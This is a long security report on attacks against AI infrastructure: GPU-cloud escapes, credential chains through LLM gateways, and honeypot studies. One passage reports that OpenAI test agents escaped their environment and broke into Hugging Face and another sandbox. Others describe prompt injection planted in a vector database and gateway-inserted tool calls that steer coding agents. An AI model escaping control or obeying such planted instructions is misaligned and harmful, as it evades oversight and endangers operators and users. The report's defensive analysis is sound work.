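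Wiz reported another flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in May 2025. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a setup program on the host with high privileges. That program accepted environment variables from the customer's container image, so a customer could make the program load their own code with root access to the host. The Hacker News (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 9.0.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* attributes the problem to a "subtle misconfiguration" in the toolkit, but NVIDIA had to correct it, so it was a software flaw rather than a provider's mistake. The flaw affected versions up to 1.17.7. Providers that couldn't update immediately could turn off the faulty setup step.

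The attack arrives inside a container image, so it can work on a host that nobody can reach from the internet. A team that patches exposed machines first could leave these hosts until last. Wiz showed the attack on a test machine and didn't report using it against a live service. After both flaws, Wiz advised providers to add a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, rather than rely on containers alone.

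### The Vercel sandbox and virtual machines

Vercel, a cloud company for software developers, had already added that barrier to Sandbox, its service for running code that AI agents write. According to Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026), each customer's code runs in a container inside a small virtual machine managed by a program called Firecracker.

In August 2026 Vercel offered a total of $1 million to researchers who could break the isolation of its sandboxes. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* lists goals that included reaching the host and reaching or crashing another customer's sandbox. Vercel paid only for working demonstrations, not for flaws that researchers had only spotted in the code.

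The challenge produced one finding that Vercel rated critical, a flaw in the host's Linux kernel. Yibelo explains in *PwnEscape* that the flaw involved the checksum, a number used to detect errors in a network packet. A virtual machine can leave the checksum for the host to fill in and specify where in the packet it goes. The kernel checked the packet's header before writing the checksum, but didn't make sure the checksum would land outside the header. A customer could therefore change a header after the kernel had approved it.

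Yibelo's team found the flaw within three days, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. They saw no misconfiguration in Vercel's setup. Intruder's *CVE-2026-99999* (2026) dates the flaw to version 2.6.27 of the kernel, released in 2008, and notes that others have reproduced it. The kernel's developers added a check that runs before the checksum is written, but said a more complete check on incoming packets still needed work.

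A month later, researchers at Terra Security disclosed a flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. They had tested it on DigitalOcean's general cloud service. KVM uses a table to translate a virtual machine's memory addresses into real ones. After a certain kind of reset, KVM could keep using the location of a table it had discarded. A customer could then fill that space with false entries pointing to any part of the host's memory.

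Two reports by The Hacker News, *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) and *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026), separate what researchers did on live services from what they did in a laboratory:

| | Vercel case (CVE-2026-99999) | DigitalOcean case (CVE-2026-99312) |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Code running in a virtual machine | Root access in a virtual machine |
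| Shown on the live service | Reading about 32 bytes of host memory per packet | Reading about 127 gigabytes of host memory |
| Shown only in the laboratory | Crashing the host and running code on it | Changing the host's memory |
| Reported abuse | None | None |

Reading one gigabyte at 32 bytes per packet would take about 31 million packets. That is slow, but a program could keep sending them, and a password takes up only a few bytes. According to Vercel, none of the participants demonstrated access to customers' files, secrets or application data. Yibelo's *Firecracker VM Escape*, published in November, describes using the same flaw to break out of a Firecracker virtual machine and run code as root on a test host.

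Configuration mattered more in the DigitalOcean case. The KVM flaw affects only hosts that have AMD processors and have turned on a setting that lets customers run virtual machines inside their own. Many cloud providers that the researchers surveyed had left that setting off on their AMD machines, which protected them from the flaw before it was discovered. DigitalOcean patched its hosts without requiring customers to do anything.

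### Slow patching at GPU clouds

A provider can also leave customers at risk by failing to install available fixes. In 2026 the research company SemiAnalysis tested "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Its report, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), rated them on security as well as performance, reliability, support and price.

SemiAnalysis had published some of the security results early, on 30 August. According to ClawBeat's summary of those results, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (2026), the main problem was that providers hadn't patched known flaws in basic software. SemiAnalysis also released a tool that lets customers check the software on their rented machines against a list of known flaws.

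These results cover a range of providers, so they are better evidence about the industry than a break-in at one company. But as with the outdated n8n servers, old software isn't proof that anyone could break in, and many flaws wouldn't let one customer reach another's data.

### Have customers attacked each other?

None of these tests uncovered a theft by one customer from another. Wiz says the problems at Replicate and SAP compromised no customer data. For the 2025 NVIDIA flaw, a CISA assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) lists exploitation as "none". CISA made that assessment on 18 July 2025, the day after Wiz published the details, so it doesn't cover any later exploitation.

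People have also hidden code in models outside such tests. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that about 20% of a group of suspicious models on Hugging Face opened a reverse shell on the user's device. Security researchers may have made many of those models. The models endangered the people who downloaded them rather than other customers of a shared cloud.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face. Firerun reports that they also ran commands as root in another company's public code sandbox. Root access inside one sandbox doesn't by itself give access to other customers' sandboxes.

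A real attack by one customer on another could easily go unnoticed. The attacker would have a normal account and a good reason to run code, and reading memory needn't change any files. When The Hacker News reported the KVM flaw, there was no guidance on detecting past attempts to exploit it. Customers can't inspect the host, so they depend on the provider to look for signs of an attack and tell them what it finds.

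## How does one open component expose the others?

An intruder who takes over one component of an AI system can often get into others, because the first may hold their passwords or have access to a network that outsiders can't reach. A map of these connections has a point for each component and an arrow from A to B if control of A gives an intruder a secret or a network path that opens B. The blast radius of a component is the component itself and everything an intruder can reach by following the arrows from it.

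An attacker needs only a network path to get into a database that has no login, and only a key to use an account at a model provider, because the provider accepts requests from anywhere. Getting into a database with a password and a private address takes both a network path and the password, so component A has an arrow to that database only if A gives the attacker both.

### Eight components of the shop's system

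Suppose the shop's system has eight components. Seven are on a private network where each can contact the others, and the eighth is the shop's accounts with model providers. Everything requires a login. But an engineer gave three databases the same password to save time and gave the gateway a cloud role copied from another machine.

| Control of | Opens | By means of |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | Vector database, gateway's database, log store | The shared database password |
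| Gateway | Vector database, gateway's database, log store | The shared database password |
| Gateway | Provider accounts | Provider keys |
| Gateway | File store | A cloud role that can change every file |
| Gateway's database | Provider accounts | Copies of the provider keys |
| File store | Training cluster | The training program, which the cluster runs every night |
| Training cluster | Log store | A separate login for reading old conversations |
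| Training cluster | File store | A cloud role for saving models |

The front end also has a virtual key for the gateway. That key only allows sending prompts, so it doesn't give an intruder control of the gateway and doesn't count as an arrow.

An intruder who takes over the gateway can reach seven of the eight components, all except the front end. Five of the arrows start at the gateway. The training cluster is two steps away, because the intruder has to replace the training program in the file store and then wait for the cluster to run it.

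The shop first gives each database its own password. This puts the vector database out of the intruder's reach, but the intruder can still get to the log store through the file store and the training cluster. The shop then narrows the gateway's cloud role to exclude the file store, which the gateway never used.

| Change | Components reachable from the gateway | Components reachable from the front end |
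|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 |
| Separate passwords only | 6 | 2 |
| Narrower role only | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 3 | 2 |

If an attacker compromises the gateway, separate passwords alone protect one component and the narrower role alone protects two, but together they protect four. The extra one is the log store, which can be reached by two routes and is safe only when both are closed. Separate passwords help more when the attacker starts from the front end, where they cut the blast radius from five components to two. A team that considered only the gateway might think the password change was hardly worth making.

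The last three components are much harder to separate. A gateway needs access to its database and provider keys to work, so anyone who controls the gateway can usually use them too.

The count gives every component equal weight, although losing a year of customers' questions may be far worse than losing a training program. An arrow also shows only that an intruder could take a route, so evidence that anyone has taken it must come from real cases.

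### How a function for logged-in users became open to strangers

A software flaw can open a new path between components without any change in the operator's settings. CVE-2026-42271 did this in LiteLLM. The gateway can connect models to tools through MCP servers, some of which run as programs on the gateway's own machine. LiteLLM let users test such a server before saving its settings. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), the test ran any command named in the request, with the same privileges as the gateway. It required a valid key but didn't check what that key's owner was allowed to do.

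Any virtual key was therefore enough to run commands on the gateway. In the shop, an attacker could have used the front end's otherwise harmless key to take over the gateway. Even with separate passwords and the narrower role, the front end's blast radius would have grown from two components to five.

CVE-2026-48710, the flaw in the web framework Starlette, removed the need for a key. A web request specifies a host name and, separately, the path of the requested page or function. Starlette used only the path to decide which function to run. But it also rebuilt the full address from the host name and path for other parts of the program to read, without checking the host name for invalid characters. OSV's *CVE-2026-48710* explains that a malformed host name could make the rebuilt address contain a different path from the one requested. A login check that relied on the rebuilt address could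 then treat a request as harmless while Starlette ran a protected function.

The security company X41 D-Sec found this flaw in January 2026 while auditing other software. It reports in *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* that several popular open-source projects relied on the rebuilt address for security checks. On 1 June, researchers at Horizon3.ai, another security company, confirmed that the two flaws together let someone without a key run commands on a LiteLLM gateway.

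Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* gives the combined LiteLLM and Starlette flaws the maximum severity of 10.0. Alone, the LiteLLM flaw scored 8.7. X41 D-Sec gave the Starlette flaw 7, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-48710* rated it only "Moderate". A company that had put off the LiteLLM update because only its own staff held keys faced a much greater risk than it realized.

Horizon3.ai recommends updating to LiteLLM 1.83.7 or later and Starlette 1.0.1 or later. According to X41 D-Sec, a reverse proxy that rejects invalid host names, such as Nginx, also blocks attacks that use the second flaw. Such a proxy may have protected some operators from outsiders without their knowing it, provided that visitors couldn't bypass it.

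An intruder can combine two flaws only if the first provides what the second requires. Wiz found another pair in LiteLLM that don't combine. With CVE-2026-59822, the gateway accepted any token, even a single character, but gave access only to its connections to MCP tools. CVE-2026-59821 let an administrator run code as root, but the first flaw doesn't give an intruder administrator access.

An unchanged default password can let outsiders into a gateway. LiteLLM's beginner guides use the same example master key throughout, and some operators never change it. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan in which nearly one in ten public gateways accepted the default key or needed no key. Wiz ran the scan in February and found that 294 of 3,074 gateways accepted the default key, including 191 that had no login at all (Expert Insights, *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*, 2026).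 On versions before 1.82.0, an outsider with the default key needed only one request to run code as root in the gateway's container.

### The LiteLLM intrusion, step by step

The intrusion that Microsoft described in August 2026 followed some of the arrows on the shop's map. The first commands came from the gateway's own process. A gateway normally just passes requests along, so one that starts a command line is a clear warning sign, and in this case it was the earliest useful one.

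The intruders' program first read the gateway's environment variables and picked out values that looked like credentials, including provider keys, the master key, the control panel password and the database connection details. It then tried up to three ways of sending them out, in case a missing tool or a firewall rule blocked one.

The intruders next downloaded more programs onto the machine and disguised them with the names of ordinary system services. One of these programs checked whether it could get administrator rights without a password and looked for other intruders' cryptocurrency miners. The intruders then prepared the processor for mining and deleted their rivals' scheduled tasks.

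The intruders then used connection details from the gateway's environment to log in to its PostgreSQL database, which ran on a separate Azure service. They copied the tables that held model settings and virtual keys, and sent the data out in small pieces. These tables could include provider keys, so an operator who stored those keys in the database rather than the environment might still have lost them.

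Finally, they added their own key to an account on the gateway's machine so they could log back in over SSH, the standard way to run commands on a remote machine. They also set their programs to restart if stopped, and marked files so that nobody could change or delete them without first removing the mark.

Updating LiteLLM would have closed the original entry point but left the SSH key in place. The operator would also have had to delete that key, cancel the stolen provider keys and change the database password. Microsoft recommends giving such a database a private address, which stops people outside the network from using a stolen password, but these intruders were connecting from the gateway.

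Tighter database permissions, which Microsoft also recommends, would probably have done little to protect the stolen keys, because the gateway needs access to the tables that contain them.

Microsoft concludes that the gateway's role made the damage broader than in an ordinary break-in to a single program. Its evidence supports this conclusion about what the intruders could reach and copy, but Microsoft doesn't say how many keys they got or whether anyone used them to run models. The RAGFlow intruders also tried to steal provider keys, by capturing them as customers typed them in.

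In 2026, a compromise at LiteLLM's makers spread to people who had configured everything correctly. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces a compromised version published on 21 October to a master key that had been in a public code repository since May. For the people who installed that version, this was a supply-chain attack rather than a misconfiguration.

### From an experiment tracker to cloud credentials

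An intruder can sometimes use a component's network access without controlling the component. In the MLflow case, the intruder only had to make the server send a request. This attack, called server-side request forgery, usually targets the metadata service that supplies a machine's cloud credentials.

MLflow can notify other programs when a model changes by contacting a web address that the user supplies, and it has a function for testing that address. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports that the default server let people run this test without logging in and showed them the address's reply.

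In version 3.10.0, MLflow's developers added a check to block internal addresses. But according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), the check covered only the first address, and MLflow followed redirects without checking again. An outsider could supply an acceptable address that redirected to the metadata service, and read the credentials in the reply. DNS rebinding, which also worked against Ray on developers' laptops, was another way around the check.

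The security company watchTowr saw attackers use the flaw to steal cloud credentials, and CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 19 August 2026. Version 3.15.0 fixes the flaw. It isn't clear from watchTowr's warning or the official record what the stolen credentials gave access to. The access depended on the role each operator had given the machine. A role limited to saving experiment results would have exposed those results, while one copied from an administrator could have exposed the whole cloud account.

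People have tried to use LiteLLM in the same way. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes requests that told the gateway to treat the metadata service as a model provider. Other requests misused its function for testing provider connections to try to extract the gateway's stored keys. Zenity Labs tried the connection-test request on a real copy of LiteLLM and found that it ran if the gateway had no master key or still used the one from the documentation.

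A newer version of Amazon's metadata service makes requests harder to forge by requiring a special header. LiteLLM can get past this protection too, because its administrators can create routes that forward requests, along with the caller's headers, to any address, including internal ones. According to Expert Insights, Wiz regards this as intended behaviour as long as the administrators are trustworthy, but anyone can act as an administrator on a gateway that has the default master key.

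### From a notebook to a database

Stolen secrets can also lead through several components in a row. On 10 May 2026, Sysdig watched an intruder go from an open Marimo notebook to a company-style internal database. The notebook had a flaw, CVE-2026-39987, that let anyone open a command line on its machine without logging in. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, gives a timeline:

| Time (UTC) | What the intruder did | What it opened |
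|---|---|---|
| 18:23 | Opened a command line through the notebook | The notebook's machine |
| 18:24 | Searched settings and files for credentials | Amazon cloud keys |
| 19:26 | Used a cloud key to fetch an SSH key from Amazon's secret store | A login for another machine |
| 19:30 | Logged in to an SSH gateway | The private network behind it |
| 19:32 | Copied a database, using a password saved on the SSH gateway | The database's contents |

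An SSH gateway, or bastion host, is a machine that staff log in to before they can reach others on a private network. The intruder exploited a software flaw only in the notebook, and at every later step used a valid credential for its intended purpose.

Clark says the whole chain took under an hour, but the timeline adds up to almost 69 minutes. For most of that time, there was no visible activity between the intruder finishing with the notebook and first using a cloud key. The rest of the chain then took less than six minutes. An operator who found the intrusion during the pause and cancelled the cloud keys could still have protected the database.

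The link from the cloud key to the SSH key is probably the easiest to remove. A notebook may need a cloud key to read its data, but it rarely needs the login for an SSH gateway. Keeping the SSH key in a managed secret store didn't help, because the notebook's cloud key had permission to read it. Moving secrets from environment variables into such a store limits how far an attacker can get only if each machine can read just its own secrets.

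The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026) describes a second intruder, who took the same route through a Marimo notebook without an AI agent. The intruder obtained the cloud key four seconds after connecting and was logged in to the SSH gateway four seconds later.

The intruder had first connected about six hours before those eight seconds, and entered more than 850 commands over the nine-hour session. Much of that work went into writing and correcting a program that could perform every step at once. Defenders had hours to notice the intruder, but almost no time to react once the program was ready.

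Sysdig also mentions a trap that caught earlier intruders but not this one, which suggests that its researchers had set up at least part of the system to attract intruders. If so, the case is good evidence of how quickly someone can follow a chain of credentials, but not of how often real companies leave such a chain exposed.

Another Marimo intruder targeted the machines that ran the notebook rather than the cloud account. Sysdig saw the intruder use Docker's control channel to start containers with extra privileges and break out onto the host. The intruder then used a stolen Kubernetes token to copy every secret stored in the cluster. The Kestra intruders used the same control channel to read other containers' settings. An operator mapping how components connect should treat access to that channel as access to everything on the machine.

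### The mined gateway and Amazon Bedrock

KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*, a repost of a report by the security company Darktrace, describes an intrusion into a gateway running on a rented Amazon machine named "LiteLLM-Proxy". The machine's cloud role gave it access to paid AI models through Amazon Bedrock, but Darktrace couldn't show that the intruder had used that access.

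On 12 June 2026 the machine downloaded a 3.42-megabyte file from a server that appeared to offer a cryptocurrency miner. Minutes later, it began repeatedly contacting a mining pool. Darktrace alerted the customer, and the machine was soon offline.

The next day, someone used another of the customer's accounts from an address in Vietnam, which was unusual for that account. They tried to list and run models on Bedrock, and failed. They also tried to create a new user, perhaps to keep their access. Darktrace found insufficient evidence to connect the two events, so it is unclear whether the intruder took a key from the gateway and used it on Bedrock. The second account used its own long-term key, and nobody showed that this key had ever been on the gateway.

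It is also unclear how the intruder got into the gateway. The gateway's SSH port was open to the whole internet, and Darktrace recorded many short connections that looked like password guessing. But Darktrace had no logs from the machine, so it couldn't tell whether any guess had succeeded. It also found no evidence connecting the intrusion to known LiteLLM flaws.

The intruder in Darktrace's case may have used a flaw in LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271, and never guessed an SSH password. Wiz's later report *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on the company's decoy LiteLLM gateways that used this flaw to install a miner. That miner came from the same server as the one in Darktrace's case. The timing also fits, since Horizon3.ai had confirmed the attack without a key 11 days before the mining began. This evidence suggests the LiteLLM flaw was used but doesn't prove it,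 because one group can use several ways in and different groups can download from the same server.

The customer's repairs depend on the entry route, because closing the SSH port wouldn't fix the LiteLLM flaw and a LiteLLM update wouldn't replace a weak password. An operator who doesn't know the route must close every plausible one and replace every secret the machine could reach.

### Do AI systems cascade worse than other software?

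Critics say most of these cases are ordinary cloud intrusions. In SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026), Sean Malone, security chief of the identity-security vendor BeyondTrust, says the pattern in Darktrace's case dates back to at least 2018. Open SSH ports, password guessing and a common cryptocurrency miner have nothing to do with AI. Sysdig makes a similar point about attacks run by AI agents, saying that only the operator has changed.

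The arrows support this view because they consist of shared passwords, cloud roles with broad permissions, readable environment variables and access to Docker, all of which also occur in systems without a model. Other software also keeps many secrets in one place. A build server, which assembles and releases a company's programs, often has keys to the company's code, cloud accounts and customers' downloads. An intruder who takes one over may be able to do as much harm as one who takes over an AI gateway.

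Malone nevertheless thinks that a routine intrusion can do more damage at a gateway because the machine is unusually privileged. Jason Soroko of the certificate company Sectigo puts more weight on this, calling an exposed gateway "a control point for AI operations". They disagree less than they seem to, because Malone is describing the method of entry while Soroko is describing the access the intruder gained.

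Wiz says two properties set AI infrastructure apart. The first is that components such as gateways hold many credentials in one place, which is a difference of degree. Wiz found LiteLLM, one such gateway, in about a third of the cloud environments in its data, so this concentration is common, although Wiz's customers may not be typical.

The second property, which Wiz calls "agent reachability", is a better argument for a real difference. An AI agent acts on text, and some of that text comes from outside. Wiz saw attackers send its decoys prompts meant to make an agent run a command and contact a server the attackers controlled, so they would know the attack had worked. Some of these attempts ended with a miner on the decoy. Wiz didn't capture the prompts' wording, so it reconstructed them from what the programs did and from published examples.

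Adding an agent can increase a component's blast radius. In the shop, the vector database opened no other component, so its blast radius was one. Suppose the shop turns its chatbot into an agent and lets it save files anywhere in the file store. Someone who can edit the vector database could plant an instruction to replace the training program. If the agent followed it, the intruder could reach the file store, then the training cluster and then the log store without a leaked password, raising the blast radius to four. This kind of arrow is less dependable than a stolen key, because models often don't follow planted instructions.

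A gateway is an even better place to mislead an agent from. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* demonstrated that someone who controls a gateway can insert tool calls, such as requests to run a command, into the answers it passes to agents like Claude Code, a program that writes and runs code on developers' machines. The agent can't easily tell that these requests came from the gateway and not the model. An attacker who controls the gateway can therefore run commands on developers' machines, depending on what each agent may do without asking. Microsoft reported no such tampering in the LiteLLM intrusion.

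We can't tell from these cases whether breaches spread further in AI systems than in other systems on average. Researchers published them because the intruder got far or the target was unusual, and nearly all of these researchers work for companies that sell security products. A fair test would take a random sample of AI and non-AI systems of similar size and compare how much an intruder could reach from one compromised component. None of these companies has published such a test. The evidence does support the narrower claim that losing a gateway with many keys, like losing a build server, does more damage than losing most other components. The evidence that agents let breaches spread in a new way comes mainly from demonstrations and decoys.

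## Who attacks exposed AI services, and how soon?

Most visitors to an exposed AI service are automated programs that only check what it is and which models it has. A much smaller number try to steal keys, install cryptocurrency miners or use the models for themselves. In three cases from spring 2026, someone tried to exploit a flaw in AI software within 20 hours of the flaw being published.

The evidence comes mainly from honeypots. No real user has a reason to contact a honeypot, so its owner can treat every visit as unsolicited. But an unsolicited visit isn't necessarily hostile, because search services such as Censys and Shodan contact every machine they can find.

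### Imitating a model without running one

An AI honeypot has to look like a working model without running anything visitors submit. A decoy web page can return the same text every time, but a model should be able to respond to any question, and visitors often check that it can. If researchers put a real model behind the decoy, they would have to pay for strangers' prompts, and the model might help those strangers attack someone else.

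Hammouchi and Lenzini took the opposite approach with InferD, a decoy based on what they call "deception without inference". It imitates 14 services and answers every request with a ready-made reply. For a prompt, it picks one of 40 to 60 stored answers and changes small details, such as the token count, so that repeated requests don't get identical replies. It records commands but never runs them. The operating system also stops it from opening connections to other machines, so even if InferD had a bug, attackers couldn't use it to attack anyone else.

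Ollure, the Danish decoy, imitates only Ollama. Elzer and colleagues built a simple version with fixed answers and a more convincing one that keeps track of each visitor. If a visitor tells the convincing version to download a model, it then shows that model in its list of models. It can also do basic sums and repeat a word on request.

Visitors can still identify either decoy by asking for something it has no reply for. Ollure received 1,536 requests to reverse a random string of letters, which its rules for sums and repetition didn't cover. Another 144 requests tested whether it could recall a word from earlier in the conversation. Visitors can also identify InferD when it replies in milliseconds, because a real model would take seconds. A visitor who tells either decoy to contact an outside address will notice that it doesn't do so.

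### What the Danish and Luxembourg decoys recorded

Elzer and colleagues placed one decoy of each version with the cloud company DigitalOcean in Frankfurt and one of each on a university network. Between 29 June and 20 September 2026, the four decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79% of the requests were only for the software version or information about the models. Nearly two thirds of the addresses contacted only one decoy, and 8% contacted all four. Either few visitors searched the whole internet, or those that did split the work among many addresses.

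There were far fewer attempts at exploitation. In 55 requests, visitors gave a file path as the model name, pointing to files such as cloud credentials, SSH keys or the machine's password file. Another 31 requests gave an outside web address. Of these, 28 apparently tested whether the server would contact a callback service, which records every machine that contacts it. The other three pointed to unknown model stores, which could have supplied a tampered model. Some visitors put scripts for mining cryptocurrency into the definition of a new model. Others created a model called Drakonchik, and one version of its instructions said that it had a soul and should recruit students for a supposed AI research group.

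The clearest attempts, including the internal addresses, borrowed model names and Bitcoin messages described earlier, total roughly 160 requests, or about one in 1,800. The total is approximate because some requests may belong in two categories and there is no separate count for the mining scripts.

One visitor, using a Russian internet provider, tried several of these attacks in a single campaign. The visitor named models after CVE numbers, some of which don't exist or have nothing to do with the attack. The campaign looks more like the work of a tool that tries everything than of someone who had studied Ollama.

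Hammouchi and Lenzini ran InferD in one location for eight weeks between May and July 2026. It received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, and 71% of those addresses sent only one request. The most important find was 601 requests from three addresses to its imitation LiteLLM gateway. Each contained a program for stealing credentials, which the senders tried to start through the gateway's function for testing tool servers, the function affected by CVE-2026-42271.

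On a real gateway, the program would have worked through these steps:

1. Read the environment variables of every running program, looking for about 80 secrets by name.
2. Search LiteLLM's configuration file and the folders where containers usually keep secrets.
3. Look for any text that begins like a known type of key, whatever its name.
4. Collect the credentials of the machine's cloud role and use them to open managed secret stores.
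5. Send everything back in the gateway's own reply, disguised as the description of a tool.

The last step makes the theft hard to notice because the stolen data leaves in the response to the intruder's own request. A firewall that blocks new outgoing connections wouldn't stop it. Wiz saw intruders retrieve command output the same way on its decoy gateways.

InferD captured two versions of the program. The first came from a mobile network in Tunisia. Three days later, two DigitalOcean addresses in Germany sent a larger version that could also collect credentials from Azure and search Kubernetes clusters. The two versions were about 93% alike, so somebody was still developing the program. All three senders used the same unusual name for their software, which suggests a shared tool but doesn't prove that one person was responsible.

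### Why request totals don't count attackers

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. In one campaign, two IP addresses produced 80,469 of them in 11 days, starting on 28 December. The attackers tried more than 70 model names with trivial prompts, such as a question about the number of US states. GreyNoise thinks they were looking for misconfigured proxies that would give them access to paid models.

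Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* reports a similar pattern on decoys that imitated Ollama, LiteLLM and two other programs between February and June 2026. One address sent the word "Hi" to each of eight models 2,619 times. Another sent about 23,000 greetings to a decoy gateway while trying 40 keys.

| Decoys | Total recorded | Share from the busiest addresses |
|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | 91,403 sessions | 88% from two addresses |
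| Ollure | 290,887 requests | 22% from one address |
| Zenity Labs | About 91,000 requests | Nearly half from two addresses |

The busiest address in the Ollure study sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, while the typical address sent only two or three to each decoy it contacted. Such outliers raise the average number of requests per address, which makes it a poor way to compare how determined visitors were in different studies. Ollure's average was 104, compared with 10 for InferD and 14 for HIVE-AI, a set of five imitation services that ran for 20 days.

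A less convincing decoy can attract more traffic. The two simple copies of the Ollure decoy received 203,303 requests and the two convincing copies received 87,584, although about 1,800 addresses contacted each pair. Elzer and colleagues associate the higher figure with programs that kept retrying or checking the simple decoys.

Counting addresses instead of requests removes some of this distortion, but one person can use many addresses. In a separate campaign that GreyNoise observed, requests came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, yet 99% of the attacks had the same technical fingerprint. Many people can also share one address through Tor, an anonymity network.

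Two companies can also count the same visitor. One of the two busiest addresses GreyNoise recorded belongs to a block that *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) links to a seller of stolen model access. The 35,000 sessions on Pillar Security's decoys date from December 2025 and January 2026, when GreyNoise was also collecting data. Adding the two totals could therefore count part of one campaign twice.

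### Researchers and people who look like them

A substantial share of the addresses that contacted InferD belonged to recognised scanning services. Many of these services use known addresses, so they are fairly easy to identify.

Independent researchers are harder to tell from attackers. GreyNoise judged that the 62 addresses probably belonged to researchers or bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in return for rewards. The people using them had tried to make Ollama servers contact a callback service, a standard test for server-side request forgery. The campaign peaked at 1,688 sessions in 48 hours around Christmas. According to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026), GreyNoise researcher Rudis suspected "grey-hat" experts, who work between legal research and crime.

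Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* describes the same technique. Its decoys received a few dozen such requests from three addresses in March and April 2026. Zenity Labs takes a harsher view of the senders, concluding that they were probably hostile because security companies had flagged the addresses as malicious and one was an exit from the Tor network. Neither sign is strong evidence of intent, since a researcher who tests thousands of strangers' servers could be flagged too. Most of the outside web addresses that visitors gave Ollure that summer followed the same distinctive pattern. The senders probably used the same tool, but the pattern doesn't reveal who they were.

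### Miners, key thieves and freeloaders

Intruders' motive is clearest when they install a cryptocurrency miner, because the program has only one purpose. Wiz watched several kinds of AI decoy for 90 days and saw these intruders adapt to each. On LiteLLM decoys, their code started a miner, deleted its files and returned a valid reply, so the gateway's connection test appeared to succeed. On a Langflow decoy, an intruder hid the miner in a folder named like the settings folder of the coding agent Claude Code. Wiz gives no totals, so its findings are better evidence of how these intruders work than of how common they are.

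Key thieves, some of whom are also miners, also know the software they attack. Some of Wiz's intruders searched the running program's memory for LiteLLM's master key because it wasn't in any file on disk. On gateways that still had the default master key, visitors asked the model to name itself. Wiz thinks the answer helped them choose between stealing the provider key, using the model through the gateway and moving on. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* counts almost 3,000 attempts to make decoy gateways send out their master key and provider keys, from more than 20 addresses.

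Other visitors want to use the model itself. Zenity saw one group send the work of five AI agents through a decoy after using up its paid credit with a model provider. Error messages showed that the group was using the decoy as a backup for its normal service. Another visitor connected Strix, an AI agent that tests systems for weaknesses, and directed it at a French online shop. The visitor instructed it to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission, but repeated retry commands suggest that a person was supervising it. Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use Ollure to attack other people, perhaps because its stock answers would have been useless for that.

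### Resellers and ransomware groups

The best evidence of resellers is timing and shared infrastructure. Cohen and Fogel found that testers usually tried their decoys two to eight hours after public scanning. They tried placeholder keys, listed the models and checked the quality of the answers, as a seller might before offering a server to customers. The testers used infrastructure connected to a marketplace that sold access to more than 30 model providers.

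This makes resale a convincing explanation, but a stronger test would be to buy access from the marketplace and see whether the prompts reach a decoy. The 35,000 sessions are also a poor measure of the reseller's activity, because by late January 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign that looked for servers connecting models to tools and data.

The evidence on ransomware groups is much thinner. Wiz mentions that outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combined the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws, but that link didn't come from Wiz's own decoys. None of these decoy studies describes anyone encrypting files and demanding payment, which is unsurprising because a decoy doesn't run a business that an attacker could interrupt. The people who planted Bitcoin messages in Ollure asked for money but didn't lock anything.

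### How soon visitors arrive

InferD's first visitors arrived within hours, although its makers had not advertised it. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) describes decoy Marimo notebooks that the company set up within hours of an advisory (a public notice of a flaw) on 8 April 2026. By 12 hours after the advisory, 125 addresses had scanned the decoys without attacking them, and one had exploited the flaw. Outsiders may therefore find a server even if it is open for only an afternoon.

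Sysdig also timed the first attacks on Langflow, in Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), and on LMDeploy, a program for running models, in Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026). All times are in UTC:

| Software | Advisory on GitHub | First attempt on a decoy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 17 March, 20:05 | 18 March, 16:04 | 19 hours 59 minutes |
| Marimo | 8 April, 21:50 | 9 April, 07:31 | 9 hours 41 minutes |
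| LMDeploy | 21 April, 15:04 | 22 April, 03:35 | 12 hours 31 minutes |

LMDeploy can run models that accept images. A user could supply an image's web address, and the server would fetch it without checking whether the address led to an internal system. In eight minutes, the visitor used this flaw to try to reach the machine's cloud credentials, two databases and other programs behind the server. The visitor also tried a function that could disconnect parts of an LMDeploy cluster from each other.

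The length of the LMDeploy delay depends on which advisory it is measured from. The project published one in its own code repository on 18 April, about 84 hours before the attack. Sysdig measures from the later notice in GitHub's main database, because people can't easily search the notices in individual repositories. If the attacker was watching LMDeploy's repository, the real delay was closer to 84 hours than to 12.

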